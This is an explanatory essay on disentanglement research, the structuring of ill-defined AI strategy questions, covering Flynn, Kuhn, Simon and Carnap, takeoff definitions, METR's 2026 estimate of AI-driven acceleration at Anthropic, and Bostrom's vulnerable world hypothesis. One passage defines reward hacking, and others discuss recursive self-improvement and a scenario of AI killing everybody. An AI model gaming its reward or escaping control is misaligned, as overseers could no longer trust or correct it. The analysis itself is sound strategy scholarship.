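# Disentanglement research: methods for long-term strategy questions that are not yet well defined

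## What is disentanglement research, and which questions call for it?

Disentanglement research is work on questions that nobody yet knows how to study, because their concepts are unclear, their parts are hard to separate and researchers share no method for them. It mostly produces better questions, which economists, lawyers, engineers or historians can then study with their usual methods. The name dates from 2017, when Carrick Flynn used it in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* for the work that AI strategy most lacked. AI strategy is the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI. Flynn wrote for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They are still the main people who use the term, though the activity is much older.

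"Should AI research be open?" is a question of this kind. "Open" may mean publishing papers, releasing code or a finished model, or telling outsiders what a laboratory can build, and a sensible person could favour some of these and oppose others. The effects of openness are also unclear. Publication helps lagging groups catch up with the leader, which is an argument for openness to someone who mainly fears that one company or state will monopolise a decisive technology, but an argument against it to someone who mainly fears a close race in which every contestant skimps on safety. To decide between these views, one would want to know how fast AI will improve, how many groups will be at the front and whether governments can cooperate, but those questions are no clearer.

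Several disciplines can help answer questions about research openness. An economist can study how patents and publication affect the pace of innovation, a scholar of international relations can look at secrecy in earlier arms races, and a computer scientist can judge how hard a result is to reproduce. But each has to assume what the others would need to supply, and no discipline has a procedure for combining their findings. Flynn listed research openness among "enormous, entangled, under-defined questions", along with arms races and the design of governance for advanced AI, and reported hearing thoughtful people argue that openness might be bad. Flynn found the idea counter-intuitive and called such arguments tentative and weak, but did not think the usual presumption in favour of open science could settle the matter, since nobody had shown that it applied.

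### Flynn's term

Flynn defined disentanglement research as work that "involves disentangling ideas and questions" in an area where the core concepts, questions and methods are under-defined. Flynn, who then managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, credited the idea largely to conversations with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ben Garfinkel and Michael Page. Flynn's post introduced the name as "a squishy made-up term I am using only for this post", but other people kept using it. The post is now headed "No longer endorsed", without explanation. Most of it is career advice and a forecast about when policy work would open up, so the heading doesn't necessarily count against the definition, but the post is not a reliable source for Flynn's current views.

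Disentanglement is a type of research, like quantitative research or conceptual analysis, rather than a field like AI strategy, quantum mechanics or welfare economics. It could be used in any field. When a reader asked in the comments whether it was the same as systems thinking, Flynn replied that the closest match was very good analytic philosophy, and also compared it to what mathematicians, theoretical physicists and model builders often do. Flynn gave two people as examples: Thomas Schelling, who treated nuclear deterrence as a bargaining problem, and Ronald Coase, the economist who asked why firms exist. These comparisons with finished work help a reader recognise disentanglement but give little idea how to do it. Flynn thought the skill was a rare aptitude and admitted to not knowing how it is done.

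Garfinkel supplied a more useful example for the post's endnotes, the question of what the range of plausible paths for AI development looks like and how the policy implications differ between them. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did, or jump from roughly present-day systems to ones that outperform humans at nearly everything, or follow a path that resembles neither. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each defended a picture of the future but had trouble explaining it precisely to one another. Garfinkel wanted a taxonomy of scenarios good enough to support statements such as "this policy helps in scenarios A and B, but not in C".

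Flynn's reviewers accepted that disentanglement research exists, but some doubted that it was central. The reviewers disagreed about how many well-defined questions in AI strategy remained unanswered, and whether answering those would do more good than producing new ones. The doubt is fair, and the definition of disentanglement research cannot settle it, because a badly confused question can matter less than a clear one that nobody has worked on yet.

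### Older accounts of such questions

The term "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for an achievement that a whole scientific community recognises and that gives it, for a time, model problems and solutions. The book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, describes research before any such achievement exists. Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools. Some held that bodies emit particles, some that light is a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others that the eye sends something out. With no shared beliefs to build on, each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and argued against the other schools as much as they studied nature. Researchers gathered facts almost at random, because without a theory all facts seem about equally relevant. Almost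 none of the early compilers of electrical facts mentioned that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod then bounces off, because they took the bounce for a mechanical effect. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler fit this description well, since each has a separate vision and separate terms.

Planners had meanwhile developed a different idea, the "wicked problem." According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicked problem*, C. West Churchman introduced the modern sense of the phrase in a 1967 editorial, picking up an earlier use by Horst Rittel, and in 1973 Rittel and Melvin Webber formally described such problems with ten characteristics. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, and its solutions are good or bad instead of true or false. Rittel and Webber had social policy problems in mind, which they contrasted with "tame" problems in mathematics, chess and puzzle solving.

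In the same year Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, denied that even chess is tame. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed conditions that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

- a definite test for any proposed solution;
- a space of possibilities that can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between;
- a complete account of the moves from one state to another;
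- room in that space for anything the solver may learn on the way;
- where the problem involves acting on the world, an accurate model of what each action does;
- all of this within a practicable amount of computation.

Few real problems are well structured. Choosing a single chess move comes close, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. An architect starting to design a house has no definite test of success and no list of materials or shapes to consider. Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that most well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has already prepared for solving.

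Simon's account of the preparation is the part most relevant to disentanglement. The architect breaks "house" into structure and floor plan, then "structure" into support, roofing and utilities, until the task at hand is well structured. To show that organisations do the same, Simon quoted an old description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords specified speed, armour and offensive power in general terms, some fourteen departments worked out their own portions, and a round-table conference then dealt with conflicting requirements. Each department's portion was orderly even though the design as a whole was not. A known fault of this method is that people neglect the connections between portions, so a later decision undoes an earlier one without anyone noticing. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who draws the façade first ends up with a different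 house from one who draws it later.

The three accounts explain the difficulty differently, so they lead to different practical advice. Kuhn attributes it to the community, which lacks a shared achievement to build on. On his account, people puzzling over open AI research should hope for a piece of work so convincing that the rest build on it. Rittel and Webber attribute the difficulty to the problem itself, so even clever planners cannot remove it. They would advise expecting better and worse arrangements but no final answer. Simon attributes it to the relation between a problem and a solver with limited memory and computing power, so the same problem may be ill-structured for one solver and manageable for another. He would advise dividing the question into parts and watching for interactions between them.

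Simon granted that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into structuring it, which is all Flynn's argument requires. Enthusiasts for disentanglement are prone to overstate this by claiming, as critics of early AI did, that the real problem solving happens during structuring and the rest is routine. Simon and Allen Newell had already replied that, if this were so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone. Flynn's readers could also draw on the systematic procedures that policy analysts teach for structuring ill-defined and wicked problems. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* presents these procedures as part of the analysts' standard tool kit.

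### Will a paradigm arrive?

Calling a field pre-paradigmatic suggests that it will one day have a paradigm. Kuhn gives only limited support for this. His examples of the transition come from the natural sciences, and he left open which parts of social science had acquired paradigms at all. He also thought his own division into periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic", and he revised it in a 1969 postscript. There he said that the rival schools of the early period have paradigms too, and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. The later kind identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed, which is much more demanding than agreement on terms.

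Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science* describes how researchers who thought of electricity as a fluid tried to bottle it, and so came upon the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for his theory. The dispute ended because one school could explain the jar and the others could not. Questions about the long-term future offer few objects that could settle a disagreement in this way. Kuhn also linked a field's journals and professional societies to the arrival of a paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside social need. AI strategy seems closer to these fields than to optics. In *El estatuto epistémico de las ciencias humanas*, Martínez González argues that no single theory can gain lasting dominance in the human sciences in general, because of the part that interpretation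 plays in them.

The nearest thing to a success so far is in the neighbouring technical field of AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces how worries that began with philosophers became, in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, five problems that engineers could work on. They include reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot check in full. Disentanglement should produce agendas like this, but safety and ethics researchers still work in separate traditions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives evidence that safety researchers who would accept a broad definition of their field, as the effort to prevent harm from AI, often act on a narrower one and treat some work on harms as marginal to the field or outside it.

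"Pre-paradigmatic" is best read as describing the field now, not as predicting that it will develop a paradigm. Disentanglement can be useful without a paradigm, whenever it separates out one part of a question that people know how to work on. A paradigm would also have a drawback. Kuhn warned in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that it can cut a community off from socially important problems that do not take the form of a puzzle.

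### Macrostrategy and crucial considerations

Much of this work began at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its long-standing members, recalls that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that the institute started with none of these. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists, and grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It typically took up a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible and handed the topic on once others had adopted it. Its AI governance group left in 2021 to become an independent organisation. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict with the university's philosophy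 faculty over administration.

The institute called its broadest subject macrostrategy, the study of how present-day actions connect to long-term outcomes for humanity. Much of that study was a search for crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would radically change which course of action looks best. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" contains a clear example. If value adds up across all the lives that the universe's resources could support, every year of delay in settling space wastes an enormous amount, which looks like a reason to hurry. But a catastrophe that ended humanity would lose all of that value, and the loss from delay is tiny by comparison, so the same premise supports caution over speed. The argument is less persuasive to anyone who doesn't think value adds up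 in this way.

Such reversals explain why strategists worry about confused questions more than ordinary planners do. One might act now and correct later if an overlooked consideration could only shift an estimate by a tenth, but acting on the first plausible answer is risky if that consideration could make a helpful policy harmful.

### Its place among other kinds of research

*A case for strategy research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) gives a fuller classification. It focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and sorts research by how directly it guides action. Values research produces a goal, strategy research produces a plan for reaching it, and tactics research produces a way to carry out the plan. Two other kinds of research support all three. The last column below applies this scheme to open AI research.

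| Kind of research | What it asks | For open AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | How do we weigh benefits to people now against risks to later generations? |
| Strategy | How can we best achieve our goal? | Does sharing results raise or lower the risk of catastrophe? |
| Tactics | How should we carry out the plan? | Which findings should a laboratory hold back, and who decides? |
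| Informing | What is the world like? | How soon do rivals reproduce an unpublished result? |
| Improvement | How can researchers do the other kinds better? | Which past cases of scientific secrecy are fair comparisons? |

Disentanglement has no row of its own because any level may need it. Rozendal and colleagues suppose that the value of research at each level follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The early phase is slow for two reasons. The first is uncertainty at the level above. A strategist who is unsure of the goal, for example, will work on the wrong questions, and more work on values is needed to correct this. The second is that the problems are still "messy, entangled, and vague", which moral philosophy can't fix. Somebody has to structure the field, find its central questions and clarify its concepts, and progress will be slow while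 they do. Later, each good piece of work raises several new questions, until the big ones are either solved or plainly intractable and effort should move down a level.

The curve is a conjecture, and the three offer no measurements for it. They wrote partly to explain the founding of Convergence, an organisation for this kind of research, where Rozendal was then a research assistant. Their account of research proceeding in order from values down to tactics also drew criticism, and in the comments they agreed that the real process goes back and forth, with facts found at lower levels correcting plans made at higher ones. One commenter thought that many crucial considerations may remain undiscovered, but that this type of research had already found nearly all of those it could reliably find. The commenter said Convergence could disprove this by producing valuable results within a few years.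 Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but added that foundational work may need time to produce results.

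## How is a confused question turned into questions that can be answered?

Much of the work consists of a few ordinary operations, although Flynn's advice to newcomers was to read around the subject, find a topic and "do magic". Arms races, which are on Flynn's list of entangled questions, provide a short example of each operation. The order below is convenient, but researchers often return to an earlier operation when they discover a mistake in it during a later one.

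### Separating senses and making terms exact

The question "Would an AI arms race be bad?" is ambiguous because "arms race" can mean that states are building weapons that use AI, that companies are hurrying products to market, or that two powers each fear the other will be first to a decisive technology. These situations may need different policies. A treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, would do little to slow the companies. Until someone separates these meanings, two people can argue at length without actually disagreeing, because each is answering a different question.

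After separating the senses of a term, a researcher can replace one of them with a more exact concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication and gave four criteria for it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, exact enough to have explicit rules for applying it, fruitful, and as simple as the other criteria allow. An empirical concept is fruitful if it appears in many general laws. Carnap did not require close similarity. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which included whales, with one that excludes them, because far more general statements hold for the narrower group.

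"AI race" could be defined as "a contest in which each developer gains by taking fewer precautions as its rivals draw closer", which is precise enough for mathematicians to work with. This excludes a contest in which every developer hurries but none takes fewer precautions, which seems acceptable for the sake of precision. Someone worried about robot armies will rightly say that this definition changes the subject. P. F. Strawson made the same objection to explication in general, comparing it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Researchers can respond by keeping the other senses of "AI race" on the list and treating them separately.

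### Listing the possibilities

The next step is to list scenarios that exclude one another and together cover every case. Management consultants call such a list "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", or MECE. The easiest way to make one is to ask yes-or-no questions and combine the answers. For example, any race between developers falls into exactly one of four scenarios, depending on whether the leader has enough of a lead to pause for safety work and whether the competitors know how far apart they are.

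Brainstorming may produce more interesting possibilities, but it gives no such guarantee. A commenter on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* recommended Anna Salamon's exercise of setting a timer for seven minutes and writing down as many questions as possible.

A tidy list can still omit something important if its author divided the subject badly, and the best protection is to have other people read it. Flynn's draft split the field into strategy research, policy implementation and operations. Jade Leung reviewed the draft and noticed that it left out policy research, which compares the mechanisms a government could use to carry out a strategy. Flynn published the objection in an endnote and warned readers not to treat the terms as final.

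### Finding what a conclusion depends on

Flynn tentatively suggested that governments fund joint AI research projects in fairly neutral countries, with open membership and a commitment to the common good. The suggestion seems to depend on three claims: that races make developers careless, that a joint project would draw competitors in instead of adding another, and that its results would not leak to people who rejected its aims.

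An argument map lists such claims and shows how they combine. Here the conclusion needs all of them, so it can be no more probable than the least probable claim, and refuting any one removes the argument's support for it. Other conclusions have several independent reasons behind them and still have support if one is refuted. Arguments that need every premise lend themselves to probability estimates. Joseph Carlsmith later set out the case for risk from power-seeking AI this way, with a probability for each step.

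Miles Brundage, who also commented on Flynn's draft, agreed that arms races are probably bad but worried that a big new project would create more opportunities for leaks and politicise the issue. He proposed instead that governments offer money and hardware to existing developers that open themselves to inspection. The two therefore didn't need to argue about whether races are dangerous. If Flynn would abandon the joint project on learning that it would leak, and Brundage would support it on learning that it would not, then leakage is the crux of their disagreement. People easily misjudge their own cruxes, so it helps to ask each side which discovery would change their recommendation.

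### Making a claim testable and handing it on

"Would the project leak?" is still vague. One way to make it checkable is to ask whether any group outside the project would reproduce its main result within a year without permission. The one-year limit is arbitrary, and the test covers less than the original worry because a project might leak its plans while keeping its results secret.

Other disciplines can then take over. Historians can study how earlier international laboratories such as CERN shared their findings, and game theorists can study the race itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.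 This result is a specific argument against the assumption that openness between rivals must calm a race. The model assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, which critics can also dispute.

### What a finished piece looks like

Several of Flynn's readers complained that they still could not picture the product. Flynn had passed that question to Leung, whose list appears in an endnote to the post:

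- a conceptual model of one part of the field, which names its components, the links between them, and which variables the model explains and which it takes as given;
- an analysis of the drivers and pressures on a few of the actors, such as a laboratory, its investors and a defence ministry;
- a breakdown of one possible future into hypotheses that exclude each other and cover the possibilities.

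None of these answers the original question. They are things that another researcher can start from.

In a later post for Convergence Analysis, Rozendal, Shovelain, Kristoffersson and Michael Aird described a longer process that ends in a choice between plans. They divide strategy research into mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritising. Mapping produces a list of possible interventions and consequences. To extend the list, they suggest looking for options between those already on it, beyond them (such as an exaggerated version of one) or "perpendicular" to them, meaning totally different.

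A researcher constructs strategies by combining interventions, since people seldom use one alone. In biosecurity, for example, a strategy could combine funding doctoral students, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers. These interventions may achieve more together than separately, and their order matters. The researcher then models the effects of each strategy, with a diagram or with numbers, and compares the strategies by expected value. The argument for comparing them is that the best strategies are probably far better than typical ones.

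A reader said the scheme seemed fairly intuitive and asked what was new in it. A member of the team replied that good frameworks often seem intuitive, and that economists gained a lot by stating explicitly that buyers buy more when prices fall. That is a reasonable defence, but the scheme works best once the concepts are clear. For example, nobody can list interventions for a sudden "takeoff" of AI, or model their effects, before deciding what would count as one.

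### One question followed from 2008 to 2026

Researchers have applied most of these operations to Garfinkel's 2017 question about the range of plausible paths for AI development. The part with the longest history is about how quickly AI would go from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one, a change called takeoff.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly become overwhelmingly capable within a single project. Hanson expected growth to accelerate across a whole economy of firms that trade with and learn from one another. Their debate combined disagreements about how fast the change would be, how concentrated it would be, and whether self-improvement would drive it. It made both visions vivid, but they did not agree on an observation that would settle the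 matter. Nine years later, Garfinkel still listed "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "recursive self-improvement" among the terms too vague for the participants to understand one another.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated speed as a separate question. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, quotes its definitions: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories do not overlap, but a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them. A more serious problem is that the length of a takeoff cannot be measured without a clear start and end, and AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

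In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining slow takeoff by economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, far above the recent rate of roughly 3%, at which output takes more than two decades to double.

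By Carnap's criteria, this is a good explication in most respects. It is exact and simple, and it was fruitful at once because AI Impacts could use economic history to ask whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. World output has doubled without first doubling at a quarter of the speed, but apparently not since about 3000 BC. Output estimates for such early periods are very rough, and past growth cannot rule out an unprecedented technology, but the result at least gives forecasters a starting point.

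The test also helped to locate a crux. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano suggested that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thought that weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then, while supporters of fast takeoff thought that weaker systems would be much less useful. This was progress because people can observe weaker systems.

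The definition is weakest on similarity. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no period of spectacular growth, until an AI killed everybody within seconds. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as that one-year doubling. But on his view, output statistics are nearly irrelevant to the danger.

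If regulators or cautious customers delay the use of powerful systems, output may never double over four years, and the takeoff will count as fast under the test even though the technology improved gradually. People might also lose the ability to influence the outcome before output changes at all. Another difficulty is choosing which goods to measure. If AI makes half of them vastly cheaper and the rest only slightly cheaper, the index will be nearly the same whether prices in the first half fall tenfold or ten-thousandfold.

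Christiano cared about the question because, in a slow takeoff, extremely powerful AI would arrive when the world was already visibly strange and people were alarmed. Economic output is a proxy for these conditions, but a poor one if the strange developments stay inside a few laboratories.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) divides intelligence explosions by the feedback loops that would drive the acceleration. AI can write better AI software, design better chips and, together with robots, build more factories to make chips. A software explosion uses only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion adds chip design, and a "full-stack" explosion uses all three loops.

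This division comes closest to the taxonomy Garfinkel wanted, because its scenarios call for different policies. A software explosion could happen in existing data centres, perhaps within one company and with little visible to outsiders, so inspecting laboratories would matter a great deal. An explosion that depended on new factories would need construction and many suppliers, and would favour countries with a strong industrial base. The division does not establish that any of the loops will sustain itself, which depends on whether each improvement helps AI find the next one faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

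**Measuring the software loop.** By 2026 part of this had become an empirical question of whether AI was already speeding up AI research, and by how much. From 12 August to 29 October, the evaluation organisation METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the AI company Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

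Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the public numbers, mainly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range than the confidence interval, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

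The cause is harder to establish than the pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

"Twice as fast" also needed disentangling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, pointed out that doubling the pace of capabilities requires speeding up researchers by far more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so their growth rates add. If software had been contributing growth at rate *s* and compute at rate *c*, doubling the total while compute grows as before requires software to advance at 2*s*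 + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. If compute had been growing at between half the rate of software and the same rate, that comes to 2.5 to 3 times, the range Cotra considers reasonable. Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments contribute equally, with progress depending on the square root of each, then making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. A faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, though this figure is uncertain. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but several of the assumptions are very simple, and people who use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly may overestimate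 how much it increases their valuable work.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the measurement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In Cotra's summary, it applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Because the policy contains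 the words "or expects", the company could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting METR's account of the past year.

The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", so it omits work that calls for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes results on such work that METR published on 20 November. METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to investigate is a large part of AI research, the loop may be weaker than benchmark scores suggest. The assessment also covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

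Researchers can now measure one loop in one company, with wide error bars, which is far more evidence than Hanson and Yudkowsky had. The remaining crux is whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the pace several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers of its public report cannot tell how hard it looked, because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Christiano's test remains open because world output has not doubled within four years, and faster research at one company does not show that it will.

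### Two argument maps from 2019

Other writers have tried to lay out a whole debate at once. Richard Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* in January 2019, after attendees at a conference gave surprisingly varied reasons for thinking AI safety important. Ngo had thought these were parts of one idea, but found at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others. One is that a system which single-mindedly maximises a goal is dangerous. Another is that nobody knows how to give a system the goal they intend. Others are about people misusing AI, or are simply that anything with such large effects deserves attention.

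Separating the arguments makes it clear that refuting the one about maximisers does not refute the one about misuse, and that a defender should not answer an attack on one by switching to another. Ngo also noted that several arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely, but that it is a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change.

Later in 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which is built around a diagram. The diagram connects disputed hypotheses, such as that progress towards AGI will include a sudden jump, to the scenarios and research agendas that depend on them. A reader who found an agenda pointless could trace it back to the hypothesis they rejected. The diagram does not show which hypotheses are true, so readers have to decide that for themselves.

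Both maps are now mostly of historical interest. In 2019 nobody could have measured how much AI contributed to its own development, so hypotheses about self-improvement rested largely on argument. Such a map needs revision whenever there is new evidence on one of its cruxes, but researchers get little credit for revising someone else's map.

People have also applied the method to subjects other than AI. The EA Forum topic page *Disentanglement research* lists a disentanglement project on nuclear security and an attempt to disentangle the phrase "improving institutional decision-making". It also lists a 2015 post, written two years before Flynn's label, on whether people were confusing themselves with the terms "broad" and "narrow" intervention.

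### The objection from insider knowledge

The most damaging comment under Flynn's post came from someone with experience of medicine. AI strategy depends on complex organisations, including governments, companies and academic communities, and the commenter supposed that people understand these by starting with the facts and working up. If ten clever effective altruists drew up mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses about the medical establishment, the commenter wrote, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that somebody with years in the field could dismiss in minutes. If so, strategists need people with senior operational experience more than they need disentanglement. Because such people are hard to find, the commenter thought everyone else should spend their time working with these institutions or inside them.

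Nobody in the thread answered this directly, though Flynn's post had already included a request for specialists in Chinese politics or Chinese machine learning, and for people who have worked at a high level in diplomacy or defence. Another commenter proposed bringing in outsiders from the start, in independent teams that would each have a deep learning expert, a venture capitalist, a game theorist, a historian and so on, to see whether the teams agreed about anything.

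The best reply combines these suggestions. If an insider can refute a hypothesis in minutes, testing it takes only minutes, and a precise list gives the insider specific claims to refute, which a vague essay about "institutional incentives" does not. Insiders' knowledge is also limited. A hospital manager knows why the last computer system failed but has no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve, and nobody has experience of governing systems that do not yet exist.

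This argument supports the method only where the meeting takes place. A list that circulates only among the people who wrote it looks complete because they designed it to, and its neatness may persuade readers who don't know enough to question it. Flynn's critic was right to worry about this, and also right that a group of generalists cannot correct it by thinking harder.

The work at Anthropic supports both sides. Its result surprised outsiders. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR raised its estimate to about 2 times. But the staff's informal figure of 12 would have misled anyone who read it as the pace of AI progress, and Cotra, an outsider, publicly explained how 2 and 12 could both be right.

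## What can thought experiments and written scenarios show?

Even insiders have no experience of a technology that nobody has built, so researchers often study such technologies by reasoning from invented cases. A thought experiment describes an imaginary situation and asks what would happen in it, or what one should think about it. A written scenario is longer and follows a sequence of events, usually with dates. Strategists use invented cases to isolate one variable, expose a bias, find out what physics allows, or find gaps in a story about the future. A case that serves one of these purposes well may be poor evidence for anything else.

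### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

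In the paper's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Bostrom supposes that one could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without spreading the secret. Roosevelt could ban nuclear physics, but some of the excluded students would work out why. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In the optimistic version, people abandon their cities and live without electricity or glass under strict surveillance.

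The people and institutions are the same as in real history, so the different outcome must come from the ease of making a bomb. Bostrom then separately varies how easy the weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a germ that kills billions.

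The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because a smaller disaster could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing and global governance.

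| Type of vulnerability | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would decide to use it | A physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter |
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first survives |
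| Type 2b | Very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees |

The typology is useful because the types need different remedies. Policing individuals might prevent a disaster if nuclear weapons were easy to make, but it would do nothing about two states that each fear a first strike by the other.

### Thought experiments as arguments

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued since the 1990s that thought experiments are arguments in disguise. On this view, a thought experiment has hypothetical premises and some picturesque details that its conclusion does not need, and it is exactly as reliable as the argument underneath. For easy nukes, the argument is roughly this:

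1. A technology lets almost anyone destroy a city with common materials.
2. In a large population, some people would want to do so.
3. States with their present powers could not stop nearly all of them.
4. So attackers would destroy many cities.

The second premise is plausible even without the story. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, the world would contain about 800 such people. But the argument assumes that the technology exists, so it shows only that a civilisation like ours would be vulnerable to a certain kind of invention, and leaves open whether such an invention is possible. The image of the urn makes this easy to miss, because anyone who pictures a hand drawing ball after ball expects the black one to come out eventually. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is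 false.

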